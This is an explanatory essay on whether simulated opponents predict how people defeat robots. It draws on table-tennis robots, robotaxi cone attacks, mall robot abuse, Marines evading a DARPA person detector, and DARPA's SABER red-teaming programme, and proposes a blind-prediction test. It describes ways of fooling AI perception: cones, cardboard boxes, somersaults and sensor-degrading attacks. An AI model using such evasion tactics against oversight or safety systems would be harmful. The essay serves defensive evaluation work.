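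The simulator used to train the robot drew incoming balls from recordings of real play, not from a simulated opponent that chose its shots. The researchers expanded these recordings over three months with more than 50 human opponents. About 9% of the 14,241 balls from rallies had underspin, compared with 37% that had topspin, so anyone who examined the data could have suspected that the robot would be weak against underspin.

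The robot's success rates in simulation did not predict its results against people well. It chose among 13 skills for rallies. Their average return rate, weighted by how often each skill contributed to the study's results, was 67% in simulation and 43% against the participants. D'Ambrosio and colleagues attribute the difference partly to errors in the simulator and partly to the participants' harder shots, which included more underspin. A fast forehand aimed to the right had the highest return rate in simulation, 73%, but only 33% against people.

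The researchers' list of four weaknesses is the closest thing in the study to a prediction that people then tested, and it included the weakness that mattered most. But D'Ambrosio and colleagues do not say that a simulated opponent contributed to it. Two of the four weaknesses follow directly from the robot's design, because it could not reach the net and its software kept the paddle away from the table. A simulated opponent would have to predict weaknesses better than an engineer's list to be worth using.

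### Professionals against Sony's Ace

Sony's robot, Ace, plays at a much higher level. In April 2025 it won three of five matches against elite players and lost both matches against professionals, as Dunham (2026) reported for Reuters. In December, according to Sony AI (2026), it beat two more elite players and one of two new professionals.

Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports the latest results, from February to April 2026. Ace played eight professionals and beat seven of them in at least one match. It won every match against Miu Hirano, who once ranked fifth in the world.

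Five of the nine sessions were internal assessments without outside umpires. In the other four, Ace won every match against Hirano and Miyuu Kihara, half its matches against one man and a third against another. Over all nine sessions, it won most or all of its matches against each woman, but every match against only one of the four men. Hirano thought men with a better serve or more power could break through its defence. Four men are too few to confirm this, but the pattern is a reason to test against powerful opponents as well as skilful ones.

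The professionals of 2026 hit the ball about as fast as the players of 2025 but with substantially more spin. A simulated player based only on the earlier matches would not have hit shots with that much spin. Sony has the data to build a better one, including 1,243 serves that professionals hit against Ace, which *Ace! Motion Planning of Professional-Level Table Tennis Serves with a Robot Arm* (2026) compares with the robot's own.

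All eight professionals were playing Ace for the first time, which probably helped the robot. Only one, Shiomi, came back for a second session. Ace won 75% of its matches against her in February and all of them three weeks later, so she doesn't seem to have found a lasting weakness. But Ace may have changed between the sessions, and one player is very little evidence.

Rui Takenaka, an elite player who has beaten and lost to Ace, found a useful tactic. Takenaka told Sony that Ace returned complex spin serves with complex spin, but returned a simple "knuckle serve" with a simpler ball that was easier to attack. Takenaka considered the serve the key to winning, but there is no count of how often it worked.

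Human opponents also exposed an error that no simulated opponent could have found. In Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026), project leader Peter Dürr explains that the simulator overestimated air drag on very fast shots, so some balls that landed on the table in simulation flew too far in reality. The team noticed only after the robot played increasingly strong people. An opponent trained in the same simulator would have relied on the same faulty physics.

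Sony AI's accounts do not mention any weakness that was found in simulation before a player found it. How well simulated opponents predict weaknesses remains an open question, because neither DeepMind nor Sony describes training an opponent specifically to beat its finished robot and then comparing that opponent's tactics with those of human players.

### What incidents add

Laboratory players agree to a contest and follow its rules, but people who meet robots in public have made no such agreement, and some use tactics that designers leave out.

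In July 2023 the activist group Safe Street Rebel published videos showing that a traffic cone placed on the bonnet would immobilise a robotaxi in San Francisco. The case answers the four questions unusually fully. People physically placed the cones, this took no skill or technical access, and the group openly wanted to stop the cars. The simulated attackers used to test driving systems could not have discovered this tactic, however long they searched, because they can only choose how a vehicle moves.

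Other attacks reveal little about how well a robot drives. Crowds set fire to Waymo cars in San Francisco in February 2024 and in Los Angeles in June 2025. A car might avoid such a crowd by taking a different route, but once people have surrounded it, no driving policy is likely to save it, so counting these fires as policy failures would be misleading.

All of these are anecdotes, and nobody can calculate a rate from them. US regulators require robotaxi companies to report crashes, but stopping a car with a cone is not a crash. Online videos of people kicking delivery robots show that it happens, but not how many robots passed safely or how many attempts to stop one failed. Exhibitions are little better as evidence of frequency. Global Times' *China's Galbot robot takes on tennis star Zheng Jie* (2026) describes a humanoid falling on its back after the former champion sent over a high, looping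 ball. The shot is worth testing, but one fall does not show how often it would work.

Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues (2015), researchers in Japan, collected more systematic evidence. In *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots*, they watched children in a shopping mall persistently block a robot and sometimes kick or punch it. They built a statistical model of when this happened, combined it with a simulation of pedestrians, and had the robot leave before abuse was likely to start. Abuse became less frequent in the real mall. This is a successful test of a model of hostile people, although the model predicted when abuse would occur, not which tactics would defeat the robot.

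Some of the same researchers interviewed 23 children who had abused the robot and asked them why (Nomura, Kanda and colleagues, 2016, *Why do children abuse robots?*). Common reasons were enjoyment and curiosity about how it would react. A simulated opponent that earns reward only when the robot fails its task would be a poor model of these children. They might lose interest in a robot that stopped reacting, whereas the simulated opponent would be rewarded for the stop.

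### Marines and a cardboard box

In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre retells a story from Phil Root, an official at the US defence research agency DARPA. Engineers spent six days training a system to detect people by having Marines walk around in front of it. On the seventh day, they placed it in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree.

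The Marines had the skill, the motive and six days of experience with the system, but apparently didn't need to know anything about its software. A simulated opponent built from recordings of people walking could not have somersaulted. An opponent limited only by physics might have somersaulted, but it could have learned to use a box only if the simulator contained one.

The story is second-hand and describes a single demonstration, so it is more useful as a source of ideas than as a measurement. The eight attempts were not independent, since some of the Marines worked together, but even if they had been, the true detection rate for such tricks could have been as high as 31% (the 95% upper limit). The account also gives no detection rate for Marines who simply walked up to the system that day, which would be the natural control.

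### DARPA's SABER programme

A red team is a group that plays an adversary to find weaknesses. DARPA's programme Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) aims to build a model red team for military systems that use AI. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that one is needed because researchers have demonstrated most attacks in laboratories, where they control the data and can inspect the system, so the results may not carry over to real operations. DARPA's *SABER* page states that the security risks in operation "remain largely unknown".

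*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) sets out two nine-month exercises with existing machines in the settings where the military would use them. In the first, a ground vehicle has to cross terrain to reach a goal while the red team tries to slow or stop it. In the second, the red team tries to make a drone fail a reconnaissance or strike mission. Each exercise has experiments at the end of months one, three, six and nine, so the red team can learn between them.

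SABER's red team may combine physical, electronic and software attacks, mainly to degrade what the machine perceives. This is a broader threat than a rival robot in the scene. Programme manager Bastian argues in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work focused too much on the AI model and neglected the sensors, data links and surroundings.

Developers give the red team access to their machines that an enemy might not have. A tester could partly correct for this by having a second team try the attack with only the information an enemy could plausibly obtain.

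Bastian also gives a formula for the red team's effectiveness:

$$R = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}, \qquad P = \frac{N}{B}$$

$B$ is the machine's performance without an attack, and $N$ is its performance under attack. $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of producing the attack, on normalised scales, and the weights $\theta$ add to one. If an attack halves a vehicle's average speed, $P$ is 0.5. If $T$ and $C$ are also 0.5 and the weights are equal, $R$ is 2.

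The programme aims to raise $R$ by 40% between the first and fourth experiments. A red team could meet this target without causing more harm. If it kept $P$ at 0.5 but halved both time and cost, $R$ would rise from 2 to 3. Cheaper attacks are a concern because more adversaries could afford them, but readers will need to see $P$, time and cost separately to know what improved.

The formula also gives the wrong answer for drones if $N$ is the mission failure rate, as in Bastian's table. Suppose a drone succeeds in 80% of missions without an attack. If a stronger attack raises its failure rate from 40% to 80%, $P$ rises from 0.5 to 1 and $R$ falls from 2 to 1.5, so the red team's score gets worse. Using the success rate under attack would fix this and match Bastian's own definition of $N$. The formula comes from a March 2025 presentation for potential contractors, and DARPA may have corrected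 it since.

DARPA's public pages on SABER describe aims and methods but give no test results. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract in February, and Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May that includes field tests. The work could run into 2028. For now, SABER is a plan for gathering evidence about realistic attacks, so nobody can use it to support or reject a simulated opponent.

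### Predicting what people will do

A fairly small experiment could test a simulated opponent directly:

1. The testers freeze the robot's policy and search for ways to beat it in simulation. They write down each tactic and how often they expect it to work, then deposit the list with somebody outside the project.
2. They recruit people with a range of skills and pay them extra for making the robot fail, within safety rules. The participants do not see the list. Everybody gets the same number of attempts and the same information about the robot.
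3. Reviewers who have not seen the list either watch the videos and describe the tactic in each attempt. A tactic counts as working if it makes the robot fail more often, by a margin set in advance, than it does with a passive person in the same place.
4. The testers open the list and compare.
5. A second group of people receives the list and tries to carry out every tactic on it.

Suppose the simulation predicts ten tactics, and the first group finds eight that work, five of which are on the list. The simulation then predicted 62.5% of the tactics that group found. If the second group can make six of the ten listed tactics work, people can use 60% of the predicted tactics. The second group is necessary because the first may never try some of the listed tactics, which would leave those predictions untested. In Go, for example, people exploited KataGo's weakness only after a trained opponent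 had revealed it.

The three tactics missing from the list would be the most useful result. If participants blocked a camera with a coat, the testers would need to add coats to the simulator. If participants used an action that was already available to the simulated opponent, the search was too weak to find the tactic. If the tactic worked on the real robot but not when the testers reproduced it in the simulator, the physics or the sensor model was probably wrong, as with Ace's fast shots.

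The robot's engineers should also write a sealed list of the tactics they expect, without using the simulated opponent. D'Ambrosio and colleagues' experience suggests that such a list could be accurate. If the list included six of the eight tactics and the simulation produced only five, the simulated opponent might still be useful for training, but it would have added little as a forecast.

This experiment would mainly test behaviour, skill and physical feasibility. It could not establish what strangers want, because the testers pay participants to make the robot fail. Researchers would still need interviews and incident records to identify strangers' motives.

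### Why the evidence will stay incomplete

Finding rare tactics requires many participants. If one person in ten would discover a particular weakness, testers need 29 people for a 95% chance that at least one does, or 299 if only one in a hundred would. A robot working on a busy street could meet that many people in a morning, and one of them could post the tactic online. Each person's chance of discovering a weakness may therefore poorly predict how often people will use it later.

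Secrecy limits both sides of the comparison. Military testers have good reasons to withhold successful attacks. Companies may not want to explain how somebody stopped their robot, and people who damage robots rarely describe their failed attempts. As with the counter-drone data, an independent body could keep the records and publish only the number of attempts and how many predictions came true.

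Selective reporting can make a robot look better or worse than it is. A company chooses which opponents to invite and which matches to publicise, while the public mostly sees videos in which something went wrong. Sony's results are more credible because they include a professional whom Ace never beat. Results would be more credible still if testers had to announce every session in advance and report every outcome.

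Opponents and robots also change once results are public. Sony retrained Ace on shots from its matches, so a weakness found in 2025 may no longer exist. A published list of tactics gives people ideas they might not have had, so later participants can't be used to test whether people discover those tactics unaided. Each list can therefore serve as a blind prediction only once, and its results apply to one version of the robot. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) shows that even a perfect record of predictions could not rule out an adversary who acts only after testing ends, because no finite test can.
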